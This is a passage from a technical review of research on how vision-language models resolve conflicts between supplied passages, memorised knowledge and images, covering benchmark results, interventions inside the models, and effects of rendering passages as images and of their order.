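Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed about half of these conflicts. GPT-4o mini caught more, but it also reported a conflict in a third of the cases where there was none. When the models saw only one sentence of the evidence about a fact, their average accuracy was between 64 and 79 per cent.

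A model that can detect a conflict when asked may still not mention it in an ordinary answer. Varlamov and colleagues examined 120 responses that text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to false tool results, and none acknowledged the disagreement. A model that does notice a conflict may follow either source. Jia and colleagues show two examples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. In one, the model rejects a false name for a pictured subject, and in the other, it prefers the supplied evidence about a date.

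### Comparison with text-only models

Jia and colleagues contrast their results with those from two text-only benchmarks from 2024, ConflictBank and WikiContradict, which they cite as evidence that language models readily accept external information. They suggest that the difference comes from training. Text-only models learn from long documents that combine several sources, while vision-language models learn mostly from separate image-caption pairs, so they are trained less on combining evidence.

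But text-only models vary in how readily they follow a supplied passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in the passages and got answers from memory 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages and got answers from the passage 96 per cent of the time. Models given the same documents in the 2024 ClashEval study also varied widely. When their own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 61 per cent of cases and Claude Opus in 31 per cent.

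Vision-language models can also be very receptive to supplied passages. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues gave them written passages and questions that named the subject. Their published figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the passage answer in all three replies on about 82 per cent of ConflictQA items. The same model had a passage rate of 30 or 40 per cent in MMKC-Bench, depending on the question format. Its training did not change between the two tests, so a general inability to use external evidence cannot explain the lower figures. Differences in the passages, the kinds of question and the use of pictures are more likely reasons.

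The training explanation could still be partly right, since a model might have trouble specifically with combining text and pictures. To test this, researchers would need to give the same passages and questions to a vision-language model and to the language model it was built from. Jia and colleagues did not make that comparison.

Of the vision-language studies of this kind, Lee and colleagues' appears to include the newest model, GPT-5.4, which was less receptive than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures imply that, with written ConflictQA passages, GPT-5.4 gave the passage answer in all three replies on about 30 per cent of items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 21 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Studies of a different kind include other recent models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tests the later GPT-5.5 on conflicts between context and memory, but only with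 text. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on conflicts between text and images. *Believing Is Seeing* (November 2026) tests whether models follow an image or their prior expectations when the two disagree.

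## Why pictured subjects draw more answers from memory than named ones

Every item in MMKC-Bench includes a picture, so its results cannot show whether the picture itself makes a model more likely to answer from memory. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by giving seven open models the same false passage and question twice, once with the subject's name and once with a photograph in its place. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, gave the memorised country for 2 per cent of buildings when the prompt named them and 83 per cent when it showed a photograph instead.

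Each prompt asked the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. The researchers had already checked that the model could recognise each subject and recall the fact, whether the subject was named or pictured. The table covers the three facts with the largest gaps. Each cell gives the memory rate for named subjects, then for pictured subjects, in per cent. The brackets contain the gap in percentage points and its 95 per cent confidence interval.

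| Model | Celebrity: occupation | Building: country | Artwork: artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 → 25 (+15; 10 to 20) | 2 → 83 (+81; 75 to 86) | 6 → 37 (+32; 26 to 37) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12 → 13 (+2; 0 to 4) | 4 → 3 (−1; −2 to 0) | 13 → 7 (−6; −10 to −3) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49 → 77 (+28; 21 to 36) | 89 → 99 (+10; 6 to 15) | 26 → 75 (+49; 42 to 55) |
| Ministral-3-14B | 60 → 75 (+15; 9 to 21) | 91 → 98 (+7; 3 to 12) | 37 → 85 (+47; 41 to 53) |
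| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26 → 61 (+35; 30 to 40) | 22 → 35 (+13; 9 to 17) | 4 → 52 (+48; 42 to 55) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43 → 60 (+17; 12 to 22) | 81 → 83 (+3; −0.5 to 5) | 24 → 64 (+39; 34 to 45) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14 → 22 (+7; 4 to 11) | 35 → 56 (+20; 16 to 25) | 15 → 24 (+10; 7 to 13) |

The full results cover 56 comparisons between pictured and named subjects. The memory rate was higher for pictured subjects in 28 and lower in three, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero. In the other 25, the interval included zero. Chance alone would produce far fewer clear gaps, so the effect is real in these models, though far from universal. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no effect, and its memory rate for artists was lower with pictures. There was also almost no gap for birth years, on which the models nearly always followed the passage.

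Memory answers went from a minority when the subject was named to a majority when it was pictured in only 11 of the 56 comparisons. More often, the picture raised the share of memory answers but left it below half, as for artists in Gemma-3-12B, or raised a share that was already above half. For building locations, Ministral-3-8B's share was already so high with names that it had little room to rise. Paraselli and colleagues' summary, that models prefer the passage when the subject is named and memory when it is pictured, is therefore a little too strong.

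### How a model recalls a fact

The proposed explanation depends on how the language model processes its input. The model is a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each token has a vector, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer makes its additions in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, such as those in the passage. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$,

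$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP.

Earlier research on text-only models traced factual recall to two places in this stack. In the early and middle layers, MLPs at the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" add information about the tower, including its country. In later layers, attention at the last token of the prompt extracts the requested information.

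Venhoff and colleagues looked for the same two places in vision-language models, using questions without a false passage. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, then estimated how much each attention and MLP step contributed to the resulting change in the model's output. Both places stood out in the text-only models, but only the later one did in three LLaVA models when the subject was pictured. The early MLPs contributed little because the model had not yet identified the pictured subject.

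An experiment by Cohen and colleagues also points to late recognition in LLaVA models. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced the picture's vectors with those from a picture of a different subject. When they did this in the first half of the network, the model mostly named the new subject. When they did it from about layer 20 of 32 onwards, the model named the original subject, because information about the subject's identity had already moved from the image tokens to later ones.

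If late recognition bypasses the early MLPs, supplying their missing output should help the model answer. Venhoff and colleagues recorded what those MLPs produced when the text-only model read the subject's name, then inserted that output into the LLaVA model. For each model, they tested 100 questions that the text-only version had answered correctly and the LLaVA version had not. The LLaVA models then answered 35 per cent correctly on average, compared with 16 per cent when the researchers inserted the same output at random positions. Most of the errors remained, so the missing MLP output is only part of the problem.

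### What happens when the passage disagrees

Paraselli and colleagues extend this idea about timing to conflicts. Suppose the passage places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo and the question names the tower. In the early layers, attention links the tower's name in the question to its name in the passage and brings in the conflicting claim. This suppresses the recall of "France" by the MLPs in the following layers, and the model answers "Japan".

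If the question shows a photograph instead, the image vectors in the early layers do not yet represent the Eiffel Tower in a form that attention can match to the name in the passage. By the time they do, the MLPs have added "France". The model has both answers available and more often gives the memorised one.

Late recognition therefore makes facts harder to recall from a picture, as Venhoff and colleagues found, but it also makes a passage less likely to suppress the facts that the model does recall. Paraselli and colleagues kept only facts that a model could recall from the picture, so their results mainly reflect the second effect.

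### Three interventions inside the models

Paraselli and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the models' processing and observing how the answers changed. They used the three facts in the table above and the smallest model they had tested from each family (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B).

The researchers disabled the MLPs at the subject's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured the log-probability margin between the memory answer and the passage answer. This moved the models strongly towards the passage answer for pictured subjects, but had much less effect for named ones. The largest shifts came from the early layers in Gemma and Qwen, and from layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. So the memory answer for a picture comes at least partly from processing at the subject's tokens, not only from elsewhere in the network, such as the question's tokens. The result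 depends somewhat on how many layers are disabled at once. Windows of five and eight layers gave the clearest shifts, while some smaller windows moved Gemma slightly towards the memory answer for pictured subjects.

This experiment leaves two explanations for why the MLPs matter so little when the subject is named. They might always contribute less for names than for pictures, or the passage might be suppressing them.

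To decide between these explanations, the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the passage, from the first layer up to a chosen cutoff. The rest of the prompt could still use the passage. With named subjects, the models shifted sharply towards the memory answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment but replaced the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens with those from a run without the block.

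Suppose, for illustration, that the margin for the named tower is normally −3, which favours "Japan", and that blocking attention to the passage raises it to +1, which favours "France". Restoring the normal MLP outputs then lowers it to −2.5, so 3.5 of the 4-point rise depended on changes in the MLPs. If the MLPs were simply weak for names, blocking the passage would not have released so much memorised information through them.

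With pictured subjects, blocking attention changed little, and restoring the MLP outputs made almost no further difference, as the explanation predicts, since the passage was not suppressing the MLPs. The explanation fits less well with the shift for named subjects, which often peaked when the block reached the middle layers and then fell slightly as it extended further. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the name inside the passage also triggers recall, so attention to the passage in later layers can sometimes support the memory answer.

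If pictures escape suppression because the model recognises them late, supplying the finished representation to an early layer should remove the gap. This technique, called back-patching, comes from work on text-only models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used it on questions requiring two steps of recall, and often obtained the right answer by feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. Paraselli and colleagues ran each model on the photograph without the false passage, recorded the image vectors at a layer in the second half of the network, and inserted them at the first layer of a run with the passage. The memory rate fell as the vectors came from later layers, until it was close to the rate for named subjects.

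This is the most direct evidence about timing, but it has another possible explanation. Late vectors are an unusual input for the first layer, and the early MLPs may be unable to recall facts from them. The model would then be unable to answer from memory and would give the only country in the passage, without linking the photograph to the passage. A researcher could check this by inserting the same vectors with no false passage present. If the model still answered "France", the vectors would not have damaged its recall.

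Paraselli and colleagues report no such check, and they do not report back-patching the names for comparison. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, but without conflicting passages. Back-patching improved accuracy on text less than on images in about 79 per cent of cases, so extra processing alone probably does not explain the benefit for images. On questions about pictured people and landmarks, it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.4 points, including 1.8 points for Gemma-3-12B, so it need not damage recall. However, the researchers chose the pair of layers that worked best for each model, which may not be the pair that closed the gap for Paraselli and colleagues.

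### Whether these models recognise pictures late

Paraselli and colleagues cite Venhoff and colleagues for the claim that pictures take longer to resolve, but Venhoff and colleagues found late recognition only in the LLaVA models. They found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models in the interventions above, used the early MLPs for pictures as well as for names. They then trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify what a picture showed from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers did well from the start for Gemma and Qwen, but did poorly until the middle or late layers for the LLaVA models.

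The two studies may still be compatible, because the classifiers had an easier task. They distinguished 50 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, while a conflict probe requires the model to identify a particular building or person. A classifier can also detect information encoded in a form that the model cannot yet match to a name in the passage.

Nikankin and colleagues came closer to measuring that match by comparing the vectors for an image and equivalent text at the same layer, in Gemma-3-12B and two other models. The similarity rose slowly and became high only in later layers, after much of the information had already moved to other tokens.

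The choice of measurement affects how many image vectors can be interpreted. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image vectors with text vectors from any layer, using a collection of about three million captions, and had GPT-5 judge whether the closest words described the image. Across 15 models, 68 per cent of image vectors could be interpreted this way, compared with 24 per cent using a common older method. Most were interpretable even at the first layer, where they most resembled text vectors from the middle layers.

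This suggests that the gap may come from a mismatch of form more than a delay. A picture of the Eiffel Tower may carry meaningful content from the start, but in a form that resembles the middle layers' representation of text, so early attention cannot match it to the name in the passage. However, Krojer and colleagues tested general content such as towers and clocks, and did not study whether the vectors affect the model's answers. Whether a named building is recognisable that early is still unknown.

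How well a model recalls facts from pictures is also a poor predictor of how it handles conflicts. Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B each recalled facts equally well from pictures and names on average, yet only the smaller model has a large gap between pictures and names when a passage disagrees. Equal averages can hide failures on individual questions. Vo and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B and three other models on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. On 14 to 21 per cent of the questions, the model recognised the picture but answered correctly only when the question included the name.

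### Prompts that might close the gap

If the model struggles because it has no name to match early enough, asking it to write the name before answering should help. In tests of plain recall, 13 of 14 models became more accurate when Venhoff and colleagues asked them to describe the picture and identify the subject before answering. Pixtral-12B's accuracy rose from 36 to 48 per cent with pictures, while its text-only counterpart's rose from 41 to 45 per cent with names.

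Paraselli and colleagues tried a similar prompt on conflicts. The model had to name the subject, weigh the passage against its own knowledge in three or four sentences, and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples about companies, one ending with the memory answer and the other with the passage answer, to avoid favouring either source. The table shows memory rates in per cent before and after the prompt change, with the gaps in percentage points.

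| Model | Named | Pictured | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 → 15.3 | 35.6 → 42.6 | 24.1 → 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.2 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 27.2 → 15.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1 → 2.5 | 62.0 → 33.1 | 30.0 → 30.6 |

The gap between pictured and named subjects narrowed only in Gemma, because memory answers became more common for named subjects and barely changed for pictured ones. In Ministral, reasoning made the model follow the passage much more often for both pictured and named subjects, but the gap stayed at about 30 points. Pictured subjects went from drawing about twice as many memory answers as named ones to drawing 13 times as many.

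Paraselli and colleagues see this as further support for their explanation, since the early MLPs still process the picture without suppression. But the result also poses a problem for it. Once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", the name is in the context as text, so attention should be able to link it to the passage as it does for a named subject. Perhaps the image still supplies the memorised answer even when the name is present. A researcher could test this by removing the photograph after the model names the subject but before it answers.

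Paraselli and colleagues also tested passages containing a photograph, using questions about occupations and building locations. Instead of "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", the model received a picture of the tower and the sentence "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". When the question also showed the tower, using the same photograph in both places lowered the memory rate in all three models to near the rate for named subjects with an ordinary passage. When the question named the tower instead, the memory rate rose. The gap between pictured and named subjects therefore depends on whether the passage and the question present the subject in the same form, and pictures do not always lead to more answers from memory.

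A different photograph of the same subject helped less. A model can match two copies of one photograph without recognising the tower, because their image vectors are nearly identical, but to match two different photographs it must recognise that both show the same building. This limits the remedy's practical value, because a retrieved document will rarely contain the photograph that the user has just taken.

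### Where the explanation fits less well

The evidence is strongest for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ministral-3-8B fits the pattern less well. It often gave the memory answer even for named subjects, which suggests that the passage suppressed recall only weakly, whether the subject was named or pictured. Copying image vectors from the middle layers reduced its memory rate less than in the other models. Copying from later layers reduced it more, but from about layer 30 the model increasingly gave answers that matched neither the passage nor memory. Its passage rate also rose steadily, so these unmatched answers don't fully explain the fall in memory answers. When the passage contained a photograph, removing the early MLPs shifted Ministral towards the passage answer for both named and pictured subjects, whereas in Gemma and Qwen it mainly affected named ones.

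The researchers chose occupations, building locations and artists for the internal tests because these facts had the largest gaps. The patterns were broadly similar across these facts, so visible clues such as a sports jersey are unlikely to explain them all. The only other fact they tested internally was birth year, and removing the MLPs in that test did not favour the passage answer.

Gemma-3-27B has almost no gap between pictured and named subjects. Removing its MLPs shifted its answers only slightly towards the passage, and blocking attention to the passage shifted them towards memory for both kinds of subject. The passage therefore seems to suppress recall whether the subject is named or pictured, as the explanation predicts for a model without a gap. It is unclear why Gemma-3-27B differs from other models, but size alone is not the reason, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B is larger and still has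 a 20-point gap on building locations.

None of the seven models is proprietary. The interventions require access to a model's internal vectors, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outside researchers. But the comparison between names and pictures needs only the model's answers, so researchers could run it on GPT or Claude models.

Newer models trained to reason at length before answering may also behave differently. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, note that earlier studies of models' internal workings covered only models without such training. They tested four models with it, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on 1,257 questions about pictured subjects, with no conflicting passages. On average, 76 per cent of the errors came from misidentifying the subject, and the models answered 85 per cent of those questions correctly once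 given the correct name. Paraselli and colleagues exclude such mistakes by design, so their results do not show how often misidentification keeps a model from applying a passage in ordinary use.

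## Presenting the passage as text or as an image, and in which order

The form of the passage can matter as well as the form of the subject. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on passages from ConflictQA and NQ-Swap, supplying each passage once as text and once as an image of black text on a white background. Every question named its subject.

### One passage in two forms

On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text. The table covers eight models. Each cell gives the percentage of items on which all three replies matched the passage, first for text and then for the image, with the number of items in brackets. The rates are calculated from the published differences and values of $G$, the normalised gap between the two forms.

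| Model | ConflictQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 → 53 (1,198) | 34 → 55 (3,205) |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 → 41 (2,695) | 32 → 34 (3,270) |
| GPT-4o | 54 → 65 (4,049) | 29 → 22 (3,310) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 85 → 87 (1,670) | 51 → 66 (3,047) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 → 89 (718) | 68 → 73 (2,169) |
| InternVL3-8B | 94 → 92 (676) | 65 → 69 (2,723) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 89 → 80 (589) | 57 → 47 (3,050) |
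| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93 → 77 (907) | 57 → 28 (2,671) |

On ConflictQA, the gap was less than four points for seven of the 13 models. With 700 items and rates near 90 per cent, two independent samples could easily differ by three points by chance. These models also had little room to follow the image more often, because they already followed the text on more than 80 per cent of items. Several of them showed larger gaps on NQ-Swap, where their rates were lower.

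Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the largest gap on ConflictQA, with a $G$ of +42.9. Its rates of passage answers, 21 and 53 per cent, differ by 32 points, or about 380 items, which is far too many to be due to chance. The three-reply rule enlarges this difference, however. If every item had the same chance of a passage answer, the rates for single replies would be about 60 and 81 per cent, a difference of 21 points.

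The LLaVA models, by contrast, tend to follow the text more than the image. On NQ-Swap, LLaVA-v1.6-7B followed the image only half as often as the text, although it transcribed the rendered passages almost perfectly.

Other studies have mostly found that models do worse when they must read text from an image. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average loss of 15.2 per cent on text-only tasks, and *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found that answers differed between text and image even when the models had read the text correctly. These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because solving a task is different from choosing between a passage and memory.

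*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the lost accuracy to shorter reasoning. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when the problem was text and 32 when it was an image. Shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain the gaps in the table, since Lee and colleagues asked for very short answers in both conditions. But in a probe that lets models reason freely, showing the passage as an image could change how much a model reasons as well as which source it follows.

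### Two passages that disagree

In a second experiment, the models received two false passages at once, one as text and one as an image. If a model had memorised that the Eiffel Tower is in France, the text might place it in Japan and the image in Brazil. The researchers then swapped the formats, presenting the Brazil passage as text and the Japan passage as an image, and averaged the results. This keeps the effect of a more persuasive passage from being mistaken for a preference for text or images.

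They also ran both orders, with the image first and with the text first. To separate the effect of form from that of position, let $d_{IT}$ be the image rate minus the text rate when the image comes first, and $d_{TI}$ the same difference when the text comes first. Then

$$\text{form effect} = \frac{d_{IT} + d_{TI}}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_{TI} - d_{IT}}{2}$$

A positive form effect means that the model favours the image, and a positive position effect means that it favours the later passage. Applying the formulas to the published figures for ConflictQA gives the following results, with rates in per cent and effects in percentage points.

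| Model | Passage pairs | Image first: image / text | Text first: image / text | Form effect | Position effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 442 | 38 / 4 | 30 / 3 | +31 | −3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 972 | 22 / 21 | 34 / 8 | +13 | +13 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 313 | 27 / 60 | 80 / 9 | +19 | +52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 135 | 13 / 73 | 74 / 11 | +2 | +61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 184 | 3 / 90 | 70 / 18 | −18 | +69 |
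| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 335 | 2 / 90 | 2 / 90 | −88 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has almost no preference for text or images but a very strong one for the later passage. Always putting the image first would therefore make the model appear to prefer text, and the reverse order would make it appear to prefer images. The order hardly matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-v1.6-7B on this dataset.

Reversing the order changed the preferred form (text or image) for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of the 13 on NQ-Swap. Of the eight that changed on ConflictQA, seven favoured the later passage and only GPT-4o favoured the earlier one. This pattern is more regular than Lee and colleagues suggest when they call the preferred form "essentially arbitrary".

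The count for NQ-Swap is less certain. It includes OmniVinci, whose $G$ moved only from +0.9 to −0.8. It leaves out Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose image-first gap is positive in one of the paper's tables and negative in another. If the negative figure is right, the count should be seven.

An average near zero can also hide many changes in individual answers. OmniVinci reversed its preference on 34 per cent of NQ-Swap items when the order changed, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

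Both form and order generally mattered less on NQ-Swap. The effect of form on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 31 points to about 3. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the competing passages in NQ-Swap are more similar. When they masked the competing answers, 98 per cent of the NQ-Swap pairs they compared became identical, while none of the ConflictQA pairs did. If this explanation is right, form matters more when the competing passages differ more.

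Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, also found that later evidence had more influence. They kept the instructions and content fixed and swapped the positions of the text and the image. Answers shifted towards the image when it came after the text. They point out that earlier studies often used one fixed order, or moved the instructions together with the evidence.

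However, coming last is not always an advantage. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested three models on retrieved passages, only one of which held the answer, and all three did better when that passage came first. Removing the picture from the prompt did not shrink the gap, so it came from the position of the text. The results may differ from those of the other two studies because the models had to find one useful passage among distractors rather than choose between two that disagreed.

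### Image processing and appearance

Before a model can use a rendered passage, software must resize the image and divide it into pieces. Qwen2.5-VL normally adapts this step to the size and shape of each image. LLaVA-v1.6 fits the image onto one of a few canvases, cuts the canvas into squares of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a small copy of the whole image.

Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images prepared in the LLaVA style, without changing its weights. On NQ-Swap, its $G$ fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's own value of −34.9. Qwen had followed the image 1.2 times as often as the text, but with these images it followed the image less than half as often as the text. The reverse change had little effect, as LLaVA's $G$ rose only to −30.9 when it received images resized by Qwen's rule.

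The starting value of +9.7 is higher than the +3.8 in the main results for the same model and dataset, but the fall is much larger than this difference. A more serious concern is that the new images may be hard to read. The original images could be more than 800 pixels wide, so a long passage must shrink to fit the canvas, and the cuts can run through words. The copying test covered only the normal images. If Qwen2.5-VL could no longer read the passages well, its lower rate would reflect a reading failure more than a changed preference. Repeating the copying test on the new images would help distinguish these explanations.

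Turning all the text red or the whole background yellow changed $G$ only slightly, as did modest changes to font size and line width in preliminary checks. Highlighting only the words that gave the answer had a much larger effect. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, since the words to highlight would not be known in a real system. But search tools do highlight words that match a query, and a screenshot would preserve the highlighting.

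Sun and colleagues found that appearance can matter much more. Changing the style of the text moved accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and handwriting lowered it most. Poor reading alone does not explain the loss, because in a separate check two models could still transcribe handwritten text with at most 6 per cent of words wrong. *Same Content, Different Answers* found effects of resolution and text colour but no clear effect of font. The three studies differ in whether they measure which source a model follows, how accurate it is, or whether its answers agree across forms, so a style that leaves one of these unchanged may still affect another.

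An image may also draw attention simply because it differs from the surrounding text. In a retrieval test with 170 questions, Lee and colleagues placed the passage with the answer among nine irrelevant text passages. Rendering only that passage as an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points when the passage was in the middle of the list. The gain could come from using an image at all or from having only one image among nine texts. Testing with all ten passages rendered as images would help separate these explanations.

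### Instructions and further training

Lee and colleagues also used a subset of ConflictQA to test an instruction to consider the text and the image jointly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B became more balanced in both orders, but GPT-5.4 became much less balanced. With the image first, GPT-5.4's $G$ rose from +1.8 to +71.3, so it went from following the two forms about equally to following the image six times as often as the text. With the text first, it rose from +63.4 to +80.5. The instruction mentions "visual information in the image", which may have directed GPT-5.4 towards the image. Instructions to use only one of the two forms also had unreliable effects.

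The researchers tried three other remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Remedy | $G$, image first | $G$, text first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction to consider both | −69.0 → −17.5 | +73.8 → +45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −69.0 → −67.1 | +73.8 → +52.0 |
| Preference training | −68.9 → −88.1 | +68.5 → +65.6 |
| Steering, at its strongest | −38.6 → −87.0 | +77.8 → +60.0 |

The fine-tuning used 2,620 examples, most of which paired a question with a false rendered passage and gave the true answer as the target. Preference training also taught the model to choose the true answer over the one in the image. Steering added a vector to the model's activations to push it towards the text, without changing its weights. Preference training and steering mostly replaced one imbalance with another. Fine-tuning reduced the gap in both orders, but only slightly when the image came first. For this model, the simple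 instruction worked better than all three methods. Lee and colleagues still regard prompting as insufficient because of its effect on GPT-5.4.

Fine-tuning also changed how often the model followed a single passage. When the passage was shown as an image, the rate fell from 93 to 83 per cent for false passages and rose from 80 to 84 per cent for accurate ones. The published gaps imply that the rate for false text also fell, from about 88 to 83 per cent, even though the false passages in training were images. The model had therefore learned some general resistance to false passages.

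### Earlier reports of a preference for text

These results appear to contradict *Words or Vision*, in which Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". The researchers gave ten models a picture, a question about it and a written description that supported a wrong answer. In one example, the picture shows a pizza with green pepper and the description says it has broccoli. They measured how often the models chose the text answer, as a share of all answers that matched either the text or the picture. On everyday photographs, this share was 86 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 83 per cent for Claude Haiku, but only 27 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet. When the task was to identify the brand of a website, the share was below 10 per cent for five of the ten models. So even in this study, the preference for text was strong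 in many cases but not general.

The two designs also test different things. In Deng and colleagues' design, the text states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the picture. Lee and colleagues put the same words in both forms, so neither form has this advantage. The pizza question has no memorised answer, so the conflict is between two parts of the context.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether stronger evidence could explain the preference for text. They reused some of the data from Deng and colleagues and measured how far the text alone and the image alone moved a model's answer. They then predicted the answer when both were present:

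$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text answer over the image answer. The shifts produced by the text and the image are $e_T$ and $e_V$, the model's weights on them are $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, and $\pi_0$ is its preference without either input. If $e_T = +6$, $e_V = -3$, $\beta_T = 0.6$, $\beta_V = 1$ and $\pi_0 = 0$, then $s = 3.6 - 3 = +0.6$, so the model chooses the text answer even though it gives the image more weight.

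Something close to this happened in some cases. The text was between 1.4 and 3.8 times as strong as the image for all four models tested. Qwen3.5-4B gave more weight to images, but it still favoured the text on one set of photographs because the text was so much stronger. The formula explained between 69 and 86 per cent of the variation in the models' preferences, which makes "blind faith" a misleading description of these models. But the formula has no term for order, so it cannot account for the reversals Lee and colleagues found.

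Deng and colleagues tested order in one model, Phi-3.5, which favoured the text more when it came before the image, the opposite of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also found that instructions had little influence. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its preference for text from 16.8 to just 14.2 per cent. The changes in GPT-5.4 were much larger, so this finding does not hold for every model.

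Whether a model relies more on the image or the text also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired an image of an arithmetic problem with the text of a different problem, then made one of them harder to read. Blurring the image barely changed the preference of a LLaVA-1.6 model, while corrupting the text changed it about a hundred times as much, so the model had hardly been using the image. When a chart conflicted with a written report, the same model responded more strongly to damage to the chart. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern with charts.

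Two other studies also provide evidence against a general preference for text or images. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) found that models favoured text on simple questions and moved towards images as the questions became more complex. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that when a caption contradicts a picture, some models favour the caption and others favour the picture.

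### What to fix, vary and average over

If a test only compares memory with a passage, and not text with images, the researcher can present every passage as text, keep it in one position and use the same instruction for every model. The result then applies to that arrangement. Repeating the test on a sample of items with the passage shown as an image would show how much the result depends on using text.

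A probe that compares text and image forms must keep the wording of the passage constant. It should also keep the font, colours, resolution and image processing fixed, avoid highlighting, and repeat the reading check for every rendering. If it uses two conflicting passages, each pair needs four prompts, because either passage can be the image and either form can come first. Averaging over which passage is the image removes differences in how persuasive the passages are. The results for the two orders should stay separate, because averaging them would make Qwen2.5-VL-7B look balanced.

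The wording of instructions needs similar care, because models can respond to the same sentence in opposite ways. Using three wordings turns the four prompts into twelve. Averaging the results over the wordings gives a steadier estimate for each model, and the spread across wordings shows whether a difference between two models is larger than the effect of rephrasing the prompt.

Including a picture of the subject adds a complication that Lee and colleagues did not test. If the model receives a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and a passage about it rendered as an image, the prompt contains two images, and it is no longer clear which one "this building" refers to. The researcher would have to label the images and test both orders. Repeating the test with the passage as text, keeping the same labels and positions, would then show whether any change came from rendering the passage or from the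 new prompt layout.

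## Separating memory from what the image shows

A photograph that identifies the subject of a question may also contain clues to the answer, such as a French shop sign beside the Eiffel Tower. In a conflict probe with pictures, the model's answer could therefore come from the passage, memorised knowledge or the image.

### Three sources, three pairs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, treat each source as a set of factual statements that can contradict those of another source. This gives three pairs:

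| Conflict | Image | Passage | Question | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage | The tower against a plain sky | Places the tower in Tokyo | Which country is this building in? | France (memory), Japan (passage) |
| Image and passage | The tower lit up at night | Describes the photograph as a midday scene | Is it day or night in the photograph? | Night (image), day (passage) |
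| Image and memory | An edited picture with desert around the tower | None | What surrounds the tower in this picture? | Desert (image), a city (memory) |

Tang and colleagues built a separate set of items for each pair of conflicting sources. To test memory against the passage, they used questions that invite common misconceptions, put wrong answers in the prompt, and kept the image irrelevant or neutral. To test the image against the passage, they had a language model list the visible facts in about 1,000 photographs and then write descriptions with at least three mistakes. To test the image against memory, they used 750 generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand.

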